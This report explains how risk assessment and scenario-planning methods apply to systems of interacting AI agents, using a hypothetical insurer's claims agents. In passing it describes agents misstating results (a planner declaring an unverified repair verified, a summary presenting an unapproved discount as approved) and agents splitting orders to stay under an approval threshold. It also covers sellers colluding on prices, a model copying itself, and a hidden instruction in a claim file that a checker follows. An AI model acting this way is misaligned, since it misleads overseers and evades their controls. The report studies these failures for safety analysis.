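# Risk Assessment and Scenario Planning for Systems of Interacting AI Agents: Limits and Adapted Methods

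## Risk, scenarios and systems of interacting AI agents

Risk assessment means identifying how an activity could cause harm, judging how likely and how serious the harm would be, and deciding whether to accept the risk. In scenario planning, a related practice, planners write several accounts of how the future might go and test a plan against each. Governments and companies have long applied both to chemical plants, aircraft, power grids and slow-moving policy questions. They now have to decide whether these methods will work for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. These agents have also begun to pass work to one another.

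Problems start when agents pass work to each other. An engineer can often judge a machine by testing its parts, but testing one agent alone leaves out how it responds to what other agents send it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report that the Australian government supported, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The government then funded a sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that interact across company boundaries.

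Both reports treat some of the problem as familiar. Organisations already limit what each employee may do, stop the person who requests a payment from also approving it, keep audit trails and vet their suppliers. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues think that much of this extends to agents. Other practices carry over badly, because agents can act faster than a supervisor can step in and the threat of dismissal does not deter a program. How much of existing practice extends to agents is still in dispute.

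### Agents and multi-agent systems

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself, it takes in text and returns text. It becomes an AI agent when software runs it in a loop. In each cycle, the model produces a plan for making progress on the task and selects an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. (Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying human-like thought.) The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. The organisation running the agent can add approval checkpoints to the loop, so that some actions need a person's approval first.

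The loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand and the model only carries out each step. An invoice workflow might always extract the total and then file the document. An agent given the same invoice can find that the total is missing, look up the purchase order and write to the supplier. This flexibility makes agents somewhat less predictable. The software picks a model's output partly by random sampling, so an agent may act differently on identical input. A small change in wording can also change the result considerably. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues note that an error can cascade down a fixed workflow much as it does through a chain of agents.

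A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, each able to affect what another knows or does. Ten agents working in parallel with no channel between them are not a multi-agent system. The channel can be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a shared resource such as a folder or calendar. Two assistants that edit the same calendar therefore form a multi-agent system, even if nobody planned it. Copies of a single design count as separate agents because each running copy works from its own record of the task.

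Agents can be connected in several ways. In one common arrangement, a coordinating agent splits a job into pieces, hands them to specialist agents and assembles the results. In another, agents with different specialities discuss a shared problem without a coordinator. A third arrangement resembles a company's departments, with personnel, finance and IT agents that each have a standing job and contact one another when their jobs overlap. It also matters who sets the rules for both ends of a connection (the system's governance tier). This may be one organisation, a federation of organisations or, on the open internet, nobody.

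### How far such systems are in use

In mid-2026, deliberately connected agents were still rare, at least among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report. The firms included online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that sell agents. Most had several agents but had not connected them.

Company staff use agents for coding, research and scheduling. A person can review the output, or a program can test it if it is code. Systems of interacting agents are rare, and coding tools are the main exception, since some of them start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Agents belonging to different employees may also interact through shared documents and codebases.

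Customer-facing agents have narrower tasks. They turn submitted documents into structured records or answer queries by following a handbook, and guardrails make them decline when they find no relevant source. Some of these systems contain more than one agent, but typically a routing agent passes the query to a specialist agent and then stops, so often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist receives the whole original query, which leaves little room for misunderstanding between the two.

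This evidence is qualitative and thin. The paper thanks ten people for the consultations, describes the firms as a selection and gives no counts, so nobody can turn "rare" into a percentage. The evidence does suggest that many of the failures that worry researchers have had few chances to occur in ordinary business so far. But the paper also warns against relying on this, because private users have begun to run broad-purpose agents, such as the open-source program OpenClaw, and to send them to deal with companies on their behalf. A firm that built its agent to talk to people may then have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one, and it controls only its own agent.

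### The claims example

A hypothetical insurer makes the methods easier to compare. It receives one million claims a year, and 10,000 of them (1%) are bad, meaning the insurer should not pay them. An intake agent reads each claim and passes it to three checking agents, each of which misses 5% of the bad claims. A payment agent then pays the claim if none of the three objects. At first the insurer runs all five agents. Later, the shops that repair customers' cars and houses add their own agents, which submit estimates to the insurer's agents and respond to the answers.

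All of these numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't describe real insurers or real error rates. The design is also more connected than most of what the Australian consultations found.

### The vocabulary of risk

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail. In the claims example, one failure mode is that a checking agent misreads a forged invoice and raises no objection. Another is that the intake agent leaves out a detail the checkers need.

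A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For example, a bad claim waiting in the payment queue with no objection against it is a hazard. No money has moved yet, and none will if someone spots the claim in time. Hazards matter because a system can get into a dangerous state without any part breaking.

A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. "The insurer might pay bad claims" describes only a harm. A statement of the risk would also include how many such payments to expect and what they would cost. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. The narrower definition is the useful one for questions of safety.

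A control is a measure that makes a failure less likely or limits its consequences. If the intake agent has to fill in a form with fixed fields, it is less likely to drop a detail. A two-day delay on large payments doesn't improve the checking, but it gives staff time to catch a mistake before the money leaves. ISO cautions that a control may not have the effect its designers intended or assumed. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues therefore lists assurance, which means checking that the controls work, as a separate activity.

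How much control a system needs depends on what it is used for. An insurer might tolerate a checker that misses a few inflated bills for scratched paint, but it should not tolerate the same miss rate from a checker that decides whether a repaired car is safe to drive.

ISO 31000 arranges the work in phases. Identification, analysis and evaluation together make up risk assessment, and treatment follows.

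| Phase | Question | In the claims example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | What could happen? | A checking agent passes a bad claim; the intake agent omits a detail |
| Analysis | How likely is it, and how much harm would follow? | Each checker misses 500 of the 10,000 bad claims; the number that get past all three depends on whether they miss the same ones |
| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable? | Managers compare the expected loss with the limit that the board has set |
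| Treatment | What should change? | The insurer adds a check, caps automatic payments or accepts the loss |

An organisation can treat a risk by giving up the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood or consequences (for example, by adding safeguards), sharing the loss through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keeping the risk. It can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. ISO describes the seemingly sequential risk management process as iterative in practice, because a treatment can fail or introduce new risks.

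The word "evaluation" has two meanings that are regularly confused. In risk management, it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable under criteria the organisation has set. In AI, it usually means a technical test of what a model can do, often on a standard set of problems. A developer who reports that an agent "passed its evaluations" has therefore supplied material for the analysis phase. The insurer still has to decide whether to give that agent access to its bank account, and that depends on what the insurer could lose. For that reason, the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues stops before this decision. Their 2026 report adds a little to the confusion by using the word for establishing whether a system is fit for its purpose, which involves some of both meanings.

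ISO 31000 includes complexity and connectivity among the factors analysts should consider, and it states that consequences can escalate through cascading effects. As a general guideline, it leaves the choice of technique to the organisation and refers readers to a companion standard on assessment techniques. Nothing in the phases excludes AI agents, but it is less clear whether the techniques used in each phase can supply what that phase requires. ISO's *Risk management* project page lists a third edition, now a committee draft, that will replace the 2018 text.

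### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Risk analysis requires a likelihood, and sometimes nobody has a sound way to estimate one. The classic distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight (1921), whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* described three ways to arrive at a probability. For a fair die, the probability follows from the number of faces. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular building burns down today, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on judgement, because the decision is too unlike any other for past cases to establish the odds. Knight called the first two cases "risk", because they are measurable, and the third "uncertainty".

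This use of "risk" is narrower than the one in safety work, where people speak of risks that they cannot measure. The distinction behind it is still valuable because it depends on whether there is a group of similar past cases to count, which an analyst can check.

The insurer's 1% rate of bad claims is similar to the fire example, because the insurer gets a million claims a year and can estimate the rate by counting. The 5% miss rate is equally reliable as long as the claims and the checking agents resemble those in the measurement. Suppose the repairers' agents reword their estimates after each refusal until one gets through. The insurer still has 5% on file, but it measured that rate on claims that differ from the ones now arriving.

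The fact that agents adapt does not show that a probability is worthless, and Knight supplied much of the argument for this. Nothing in experience is wholly unique, so an analyst can always form a group of cases by being less strict about what counts as similar. The analyst can also check how often a given person's past judgements turned out right. The well-sorted fire statistics and the pure guess differ only in degree. But because agents adapt, anyone who offers a probability must say which past cases it rests on and why they still apply. ISO makes the milder concession that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, and it recommends combining techniques.

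RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page from the American policy research institute, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Once the repairers' agents arrive, the insurer may face all three problems. Its analysts may disagree about whether those agents will learn what the checkers let through, and there is no past record of how fast they would learn it. The insurer and its customers may also disagree about how many honest claimants should wait longer to prevent one bad claim from being paid.

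*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that the usual reliance on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposes looking for actions today that hold up across many plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Lempert has an interest in the matter because he helped develop this alternative.

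Roughly, risk assessment estimates what could go wrong with a particular system in particular surroundings, how often, and how much damage it would do, while scenario planning changes the surroundings. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan without claiming that the future will turn out that way. For the insurer, a risk assessment might estimate next year's losses from bad claims with the present five agents. One scenario might describe a market in which nearly every repairer negotiates through an agent, and another might have the regulator require a person to approve each payment. The loss estimate would be wrong in both scenarios, and the insurer would learn in advance which parts of it to redo.

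## How established methods infer a system's risk from its parts

Component-based analysis estimates a system's risk by working out how each part can fail and combining the results. Engineers use it to estimate how often a plant will explode, because they cannot count past explosions of that plant, but valves and pumps fail often enough to count. The method also suits the insurer in the claims example, which can measure how often one checking agent misses a bad claim but may have no record of all three missing the same one.

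Some methods start from a broken part and trace the effects forward, while others start from the harm and trace the causes back. Analysts use the most familiar tool, the risk matrix, to sort risks they have already found rather than to trace causes or effects.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe the steps in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The organisation first defines the levels on each scale, typically three to five, and chooses the period the likelihoods cover, such as the next year. It then assigns each cell a priority and may set rules based on these priorities, such as always treating a risk at the top of both scales. Finally, analysts place each risk in a cell.

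The insurer might use this matrix for its yearly losses:

| Chance within a year | Loss under $100,000 | $100,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose there is an 11% chance that a software error causes some bills to be paid twice, at a cost of $110,000. This risk falls in the middle cell of the matrix and gets medium priority. A 9% chance that a fraud ring takes $900,000 gets low priority. The matrix therefore ranks the error above the fraud, even though the expected loss is $12,100 from the error and $81,000 from the fraud.

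Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this is a general defect. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. When the severe risks are also the rare ones, as many of an insurer's are, the ratings can be "worse than useless", meaning that a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

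The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the risks. If the insurer splits "fraud ring" into ten kinds of fraud, each is less likely than the whole, and all ten may end up in the bottom row. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise describing every risk at a similar level of detail. They still strongly recommend matrices, because a matrix lets a company compare different kinds of risk and show them to its leadership. Cox is less enthusiastic but doesn't call for abandoning matrices. He advises using them with caution and carefully explaining the judgements they contain. He also notes that little research has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. Given this evidence, a matrix is acceptable for displaying risks, but the insurer should compute expected losses separately wherever it has the numbers.

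### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts by listing the system's components and, for each one, the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the whole system and the controls already in place. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where a high score means that existing checks would probably not catch it. They multiply the three scores into a risk priority number and work through the failures from the highest number down.

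One line of the insurer's worksheet could look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake agent | Omits a detail that the checkers need | All three checkers may pass a bad claim | Staff reread a weekly sample | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |

The multiplication is hard to justify because the scores are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. A second line with scores of 5, 5 and 4 has a product of 100, so it ranks above the intake agent's 96. If the team renumbers the severity scale so that each step doubles the one before (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), level 8 becomes 128 and level 5 becomes 16. The products are then 1,536 for the intake agent and 320 for the second line, which reverses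 the ranking even though the order of the severities is the same. The team can reasonably use priority numbers to decide which line to discuss first, but not to measure how much risk a line carries.

FMEA can also use real probabilities. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) work through an example in the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. Two amplifiers run in parallel, and each fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes "open", which is harmless because the other keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The last 5% cover 28 rarer failure modes, which the analyst also counts as fatal to be safe. Each amplifier therefore contributes 1 in 10,000 to the system's failure probability, for a total of 2 in 10,000. Treating every failure as fatal would have given 2 in 1,000, which is ten times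 as high.

FMEA does not consider combinations of faults, as Stamatelatos and colleagues note. If one of three checking agents misses a bad claim, the other two can still object, so the team records the miss as non-critical, just as it would an open amplifier. The team records the same for each checker, but no line of the worksheet covers the case in which all three miss the same claim. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that FMEA can turn into filling out forms, which they call "completely futile".

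### The fault tree

A fault tree shows how failures can combine to cause one undesired outcome, called the top event. Starting from that event, the analyst traces its possible immediate causes, then their possible causes, until reaching basic events with known failure rates. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate needs only one of them.

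For the insurer, the top event is "the insurer pays a bad claim". In the simplest tree, four basic events sit under one AND gate: the claim is bad, and the first, second and third checkers each miss it. The payment agent pays whenever nobody objects, so it adds no further condition. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000125

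That is 1.25 in a million, so with one million claims a year, the insurer should expect about 1.25 bad payments a year. Of the 10,000 bad claims, 500 get past the first checker, 25 of those get past the second, and 1.25 get past the third. On paper, adding the second and third checkers cuts bad payments from 500 to 1.25, a factor of 400.

The analyst can add other routes to a bad payment to the fault tree. In the FMEA worksheet, the intake agent sometimes omitted a detail that the checkers need. Suppose this happens to 1 bad claim in 1,000 and that all three checkers then pass it. The analyst adds an OR gate, because either route can now lead to a bad payment. The new route contributes 10 bad payments a year, which raises the total from 1.25, the figure for three separate misses alone, to about 11.25.

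Engineers call each route a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events just sufficient to cause the top event. Here one set consists of a bad claim and three misses, and the other of a bad claim and one omission. The insurer can use this list to decide where to spend money. A fourth checker would reduce payments through the first route from 1.25 to about 0.06 but would not affect the 10 through the second. A better intake form might prevent most of those. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events matter much to the result. They consider the tree's structure as informative as its numbers, and the insurer could have found the weak point at intake without knowing any rates.

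A fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst judged realistic for one top event, not every way the system can fail. It also treats each event as either happening or not, so a checker that passes a claim while expressing mild doubt must be recorded as either a miss or a catch.

Feedback also needs special treatment in a fault tree. If system A sends a signal to B and B sends one back, a literal tree would show A causing its own failure, so the analyst cuts the loop and counts only faults that begin inside each system. This may lose little for a rocket engine and its controller, but when a repairer's agent rewrites an estimate after each refusal, the insurer needs to study the loop itself.

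### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs the other way. The analyst picks an initiating event and asks what happens next, splitting the path at each point where a control may work or fail. Suppose the initiating event is that a bad claim clears all three checks, 1.25 times a year. The insurer holds large payments for two days, and 20% of these claims are large. Staff catch 60% of the bad claims that they hold. The tree then has three endings:

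| Path | Calculation | Times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small claim, paid at once | 1.25 × 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Large claim, held and caught | 1.25 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Large claim, held and paid anyway | 1.25 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.10 |

Each probability in an event tree is conditional on everything earlier in the path. The 60% must therefore be the staff's success rate on large bad claims that three checkers have missed. A rate measured on ordinary bad claims could be much too high, since the claims that pass the checks are probably the better forgeries.

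Large studies combine event trees, which lay out the accident sequences, with fault trees, which give the probability that a given system in a sequence fails. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a full analysis of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

A bow-tie diagram shows an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, usually without numbers. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and the consequences. The insurer could put "a bad claim waits in the payment queue with no objection" in the middle. A form with fixed fields would then be a preventive control against careless intake, and the two-day hold would be a reactive control against the loss. Fuller versions also show what could disable a control, such as a holiday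 week when nobody reviews the held payments.

The diagram makes it easy to spot a cause that has no control against it. But Koessler and Schuett call it prone to over-simplification, because it leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and controls. A reader who sees three controls on a path may think the path is well protected, even if the same two staff members operate all three.

### The hazard and operability study

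A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a workshop in which a team divides the system into elements and states what the designers intended each one to do. A facilitator then reads out guide words such as "no", "less" or "late", and for each word the team asks how the element could depart from that intention, why, and with what effect. The guide words help the team identify failures they would not otherwise have thought of.

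Suppose the team examines the handover from the intake agent to the checkers. Every checker is meant to receive all the relevant facts and to answer before the payment agent acts.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | One checker never receives the claim | It raises no objection, so the claim proceeds as if it had passed |
| Less | The summary omits the date of the damage | The checkers cannot see that the policy had lapsed |
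| As well as | The claimant's file contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim | A checker follows the instruction |
| Late | An objection arrives after the payment | The money has already left |

The first row shows a design error that does not appear in the fault tree. A crashed checker has the same effect as one that approves, because neither objects. The insurer should require three explicit approvals. This finding doesn't depend on a failure rate, and it concerns the link between agents more than any one agent. The team could find the error because the design specifies a correct handover. When an agent chooses its own steps toward a broad goal, the team has much less to compare its behavior against.

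### The assumptions behind the numbers

The figure of 1.25 needs five assumptions. The methods do not all share them, which matters to an analyst deciding what to keep.

| Assumption | What it means for the 1.25 | Which methods need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts can list the parts and their failures | A bad payment requires three separate misses, and there is no other route | FMEA, fault tree, event tree, bow-tie and HAZOP; a matrix needs only a list of risks |
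| Failures are independent, or their dependence is known | The second and third checkers still miss 5% of the claims that earlier checkers missed | Fault and event trees with numbers; a bow-tie if the reader counts its controls as separate barriers |
| Rates are stable | Next year's 1% and 5% will match last year's | Fault and event trees with numbers; likelihood ratings in a matrix and occurrence scores in FMEA |
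| The system's boundary is fixed | Five agents process the claims, and nobody connects a sixth | FMEA, fault tree, event tree, bow-tie and HAZOP; a matrix inherits the boundary of whatever analysis supplies its ratings |
| A failure has an identifiable trigger | At some moment a checker misses a particular claim | Fault tree, event tree and bow-tie; FMEA and HAZOP need a definite failure or deviation |

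This division partly follows Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), who looked for methods to study AI coding agents inside a company that develops them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they set aside every method in the table except the matrix, which they do not discuss. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace harm to broken parts and need a clear trigger, which may not exist when people lose control gradually. They also object that HAZOP requires a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial dynamics, and that FMEA treats components one by one.

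An analyst can add an interaction to a fault tree as easily as a broken valve, so the case against fault trees is a little too strong. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that the trees typically cross system boundaries and have been of great benefit in finding interactions that defeat redundancy. But the analyst must think of an interaction before adding it, and the warning from Reid and colleagues that a collection of safe agents may not be safe suggests that analysts will miss some.

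The NASA manual says that analysts generally leave human errors of commission out of fault trees. In these errors, someone takes a wrong action instead of omitting the right one. The range of possible wrong actions has no clear limit, and their probabilities are hard to assess. A language-model agent with access to email and a payment system raises the same difficulty, because failing to send an objection is one event, but the agent could do thousands of other things instead.

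Dependence is less of a problem for the method, because engineers have long known how to include it. In the manual's example, three redundant components each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so all three fail independently with a probability of 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance of losing them all rises to 1 in 100,000. The analyst adds this common-cause failure to the tree as a separate event. According to the manual, a cut set made up of identical components is a warning sign of such failures. The insurer's three checkers would form such a set if they ran on the same model, and the calculation would then need a rate for shared misses, which nobody has yet measured.

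### The record, and an early case for using it on AI

These methods have long been used in industries where mistakes can kill people. In the United States, nuclear operators took up probabilistic analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the original *Fault Tree Handbook* for the country's nuclear regulator after a review group concluded that the regulator could and should use fault and event trees more widely.

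Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Stamatelatos and colleagues cite this history in arguing for a return to quantitative analysis. They also say that fault trees have repeatedly exposed weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed. However, they teach the method themselves, and they offer no comparison with similar projects that did not use it. Even so, this is more evidence than there is for any method designed for AI agents.

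The methods are also easy to audit. Someone who doubts the figure of 1.25 can ask which claims the insurer used to measure the 0.05, or why a branch is missing. An expert's overall impression that the system is "low risk" can't be checked this way. Many faults in AI agents are also ordinary. A payment agent may pay the same bill twice or lack an upper limit on transfers, and an FMEA team would probably catch both in an afternoon without any theory of how agents interact.

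Koessler and Schuett made an early case for applying such techniques to AI. They addressed companies trying to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and focused on catastrophic risks, such as events that kill several million people. Starting from an international standard, they found more than 100 risk assessment techniques and selected ten. For example, they suggested a bow-tie for a model copying itself during training, with access barriers on the left and automatic detection of copies and a response plan on the right. They conceded that the ten techniques would not be sufficient, but thought companies should take the simple step of learning from other industries.

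They recommend bow-ties and strongly recommend matrices, but they exclude FMEA, HAZOP, event trees and fault trees as traditional hardware techniques that may be too simple for catastrophic AI risk. They do include system-theoretic process analysis, a newer method that looks for unsafe control across a whole system. Excluding the trees is somewhat awkward, since by their own account a bow-tie contains a fault tree and an event tree. And even if the excluded techniques are too simple for civilisation-scale catastrophe, they may still suit an insurer checking its payment queue. They also say companies should reconsider these techniques if, among other things, the companies come to use one AI system to keep another in check. The insurer will be doing this on a small scale once its checkers face estimates from the repairers' agents.

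## Failures that arise between agents

Suppose the insurer tests each of its five agents thoroughly and all of them pass. Critics of component-based analysis hold that the insurer still knows little about how the five will behave together. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Component-based analysis infers the safety of a system from the safety of its parts.
2. Some failures of multi-agent systems exist only in the interaction between agents.
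3. An analyst can therefore examine every agent completely and still miss those failures.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues write that failures "do not decompose across individual agents" and conclude that governance has to target the system of interacting agents.

Suppose two of the insurer's agents may each offer a customer up to $30 for a delay, and the board caps such payments at $50 per customer. A customer complains to both agents and receives $60. Each agent kept to its limit, but together they exceeded the cap on the customer's total, which neither agent's instructions mention. This is an emergent failure, meaning one that interaction produces and that tests of each agent alone would not show.

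The premise about component-based analysis is only partly true. It fits FMEA and testing each agent by itself, but it is less accurate for HAZOP, which examines handovers, and for fault trees, which can include any interaction the analyst thinks of. The argument is therefore strongest against an organisation that only tests its agents one at a time.

The word "completely" needs care too. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent by its policy π. This is a rule that takes the agent's history h (everything it has observed, received and done so far) and gives a probability for each action a that it might take next. If n agents act at the same moment, the probability of a particular combination of actions is

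π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

An analyst who knew every agent's policy, every connection and how the environment responds could in principle repeat this step by step and work out how often the system fails. But nobody fully knows a language model's policy, because the possible histories are practically endless and a tester tries perhaps a few thousand. The tester also writes those histories, whereas in operation the other agents write much of the history. The conclusion therefore holds for any test that people can carry out.

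### Four mechanisms

How much a failure depends on interaction varies with the mechanism behind it.

In a cascade, one agent makes an error and later agents build on it. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the records of a software-repair system. One agent reported that a library still had to be installed before the test could run, but it also included the output it predicted. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real test result and declared the repair verified.

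Component-based analysis works fairly well for cascades, because the error starts in one agent and an analyst can calculate how errors accumulate. If five agents work in a row, each is right 98% of the time and nobody corrects a mistake, the chain is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). But the analyst has to know whether later agents correct the errors of earlier ones, which a test on clean input can't show. In a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, the later agents in a chain of planner, executor and critic corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Reid and colleagues accept that many of the failures in their 2026 report pass on or amplify the failure of a single agent.

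Miscommunication can happen without any one step looking like a serious error. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. In one run, an agent's summary left out the lack of approval, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email presented the discount to the customer as approved.

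For handovers like these, Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms instead of free text and rank them among the most effective controls. The experiment gives some reason for caution, because the agents misstated the status of the decision in 43 of 150 database entries but in only 3 of 146 summaries. A form preserves a detail only if it has a place for it, and "one manager likes this, but the committee hasn't approved it" may not fit any of the options.

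Agents also make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, which researchers call deficient theory of mind. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent private documents and access to a directory of the others. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In one antitrust case, the lead agent stated in its final document that nobody had provided an expert's report. Another agent in the directory had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted it.

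Whether agents contacted each other depended heavily on whether the task's wording named the documents that other agents held. A tester who names those documents therefore removes the failure to make contact from the test. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They built the scenarios to diagnose failures, so the runs don't show how common such failures are in ordinary business.

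Finally, agents with sensible goals can produce a bad joint result. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes a hypothetical company where one agent keeps products in stock and another protects cash flow. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above a threshold, and the stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to stay below it. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Of the four mechanisms, this one comes closest to a failure that exists only in interaction, because each agent would pass a test against its own target.

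### How the lists of failures fit together

The 2025 Australian report sorts these failures into six modes, mostly by mechanism. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI. They sort failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they want the same thing. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because they want different things. In collusion, they cooperate at the expense of others.

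Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked from records of real runs instead. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The lists match only loosely:

| Australian failure mode (2025) | Category by goals | Nearest entries in MAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
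| Cascading reliability failures | Miscoordination | Missing or incorrect verification |
| Communication failures | Miscoordination | Failing to ask for clarification |
| Deficient theory of mind | Miscoordination | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Any of the three | None |
| Conformity bias | Miscoordination | Incorrect verification, in part |
| Monoculture collapse | None | None |

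MAST has no entry for collusion because Cemri and colleagues studied teams of agents with a common task. Monoculture collapse, in which agents fail together because they share a model, fits neither of the other lists because it can happen without any contact between the agents. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues therefore reclassified shared models and conformity as risk factors, which make failures more likely but are not failures themselves. This change is useful to an analyst because risk factors can be found early. The insurer can tell from its system's design whether three checkers share a model, long before any of them fails.

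### What experiments have measured

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems. Human experts analysed about 150 of them to develop categories of failure, and a language model then labelled most of the records. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%.

The groups don't cleanly separate failures between agents from other failures, so the figures don't establish that about a third arise between agents. The misalignment group includes a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen inside a single agent, while the verification group includes agents that fail to check the work of others. The systems also ran on models that are now old, and they worked on coding, mathematics and similar test problems. Based on the figures, failures between agents were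 probably a large minority in those systems, but the insurer can't use them as a failure rate.

Huang and colleagues tested for fifteen risks, including collusion, deference to authority and following outdated instructions, using a controlled simulation for each. To test for collusion, they had three seller agents offer identical goods that cost 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, the sellers posted prices and could message one another. The cheapest seller earned its price minus 10, and tied sellers split the profit. If all three charge 15, each earns about 1.67 per round, while a seller who undercuts the others at 14 earns 4 in that round. A high price is therefore stable only if each seller expects to lose more in later rounds by undercutting than it gains now.

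None of the agents' instructions mentioned collusion. Prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs when the agents were told only to maximise profit, in none of 5 when they were also advised to value long-term returns, and in 3 of 5 when they had both that advice and a patient, long-term persona. Huang and colleagues suspect that the persona matters, but the samples are too small to tell. If the persona had no effect and 3 of the 10 runs with the long-term advice colluded anyway, all three would fall into the same group of five about one time in six. Their definition of collusion also requires that no seller could gain by deviating, but their test looked only at prices.

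In another simulation, three agents (A, B and C) shared one processor, and each had to complete a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage. Each hour after the first 20 cost five times as much. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When promoting another agent was free, A and C tended to promote each other until both had finished, and B never finished. Huang and colleagues count this as a monopolisation failure.

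The rules make it less obvious that the alliance's result was bad. If nobody had used the promotion, the three long stages would have taken 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded its short stage. The alliance completed two jobs, while the plain queue would have completed none. With a fee of $80 per promotion, the alliance broke up sooner and there were fewer monopolisation failures, but only A finished its job. An analyst has to say what the system was supposed to achieve before calling a joint result bad.

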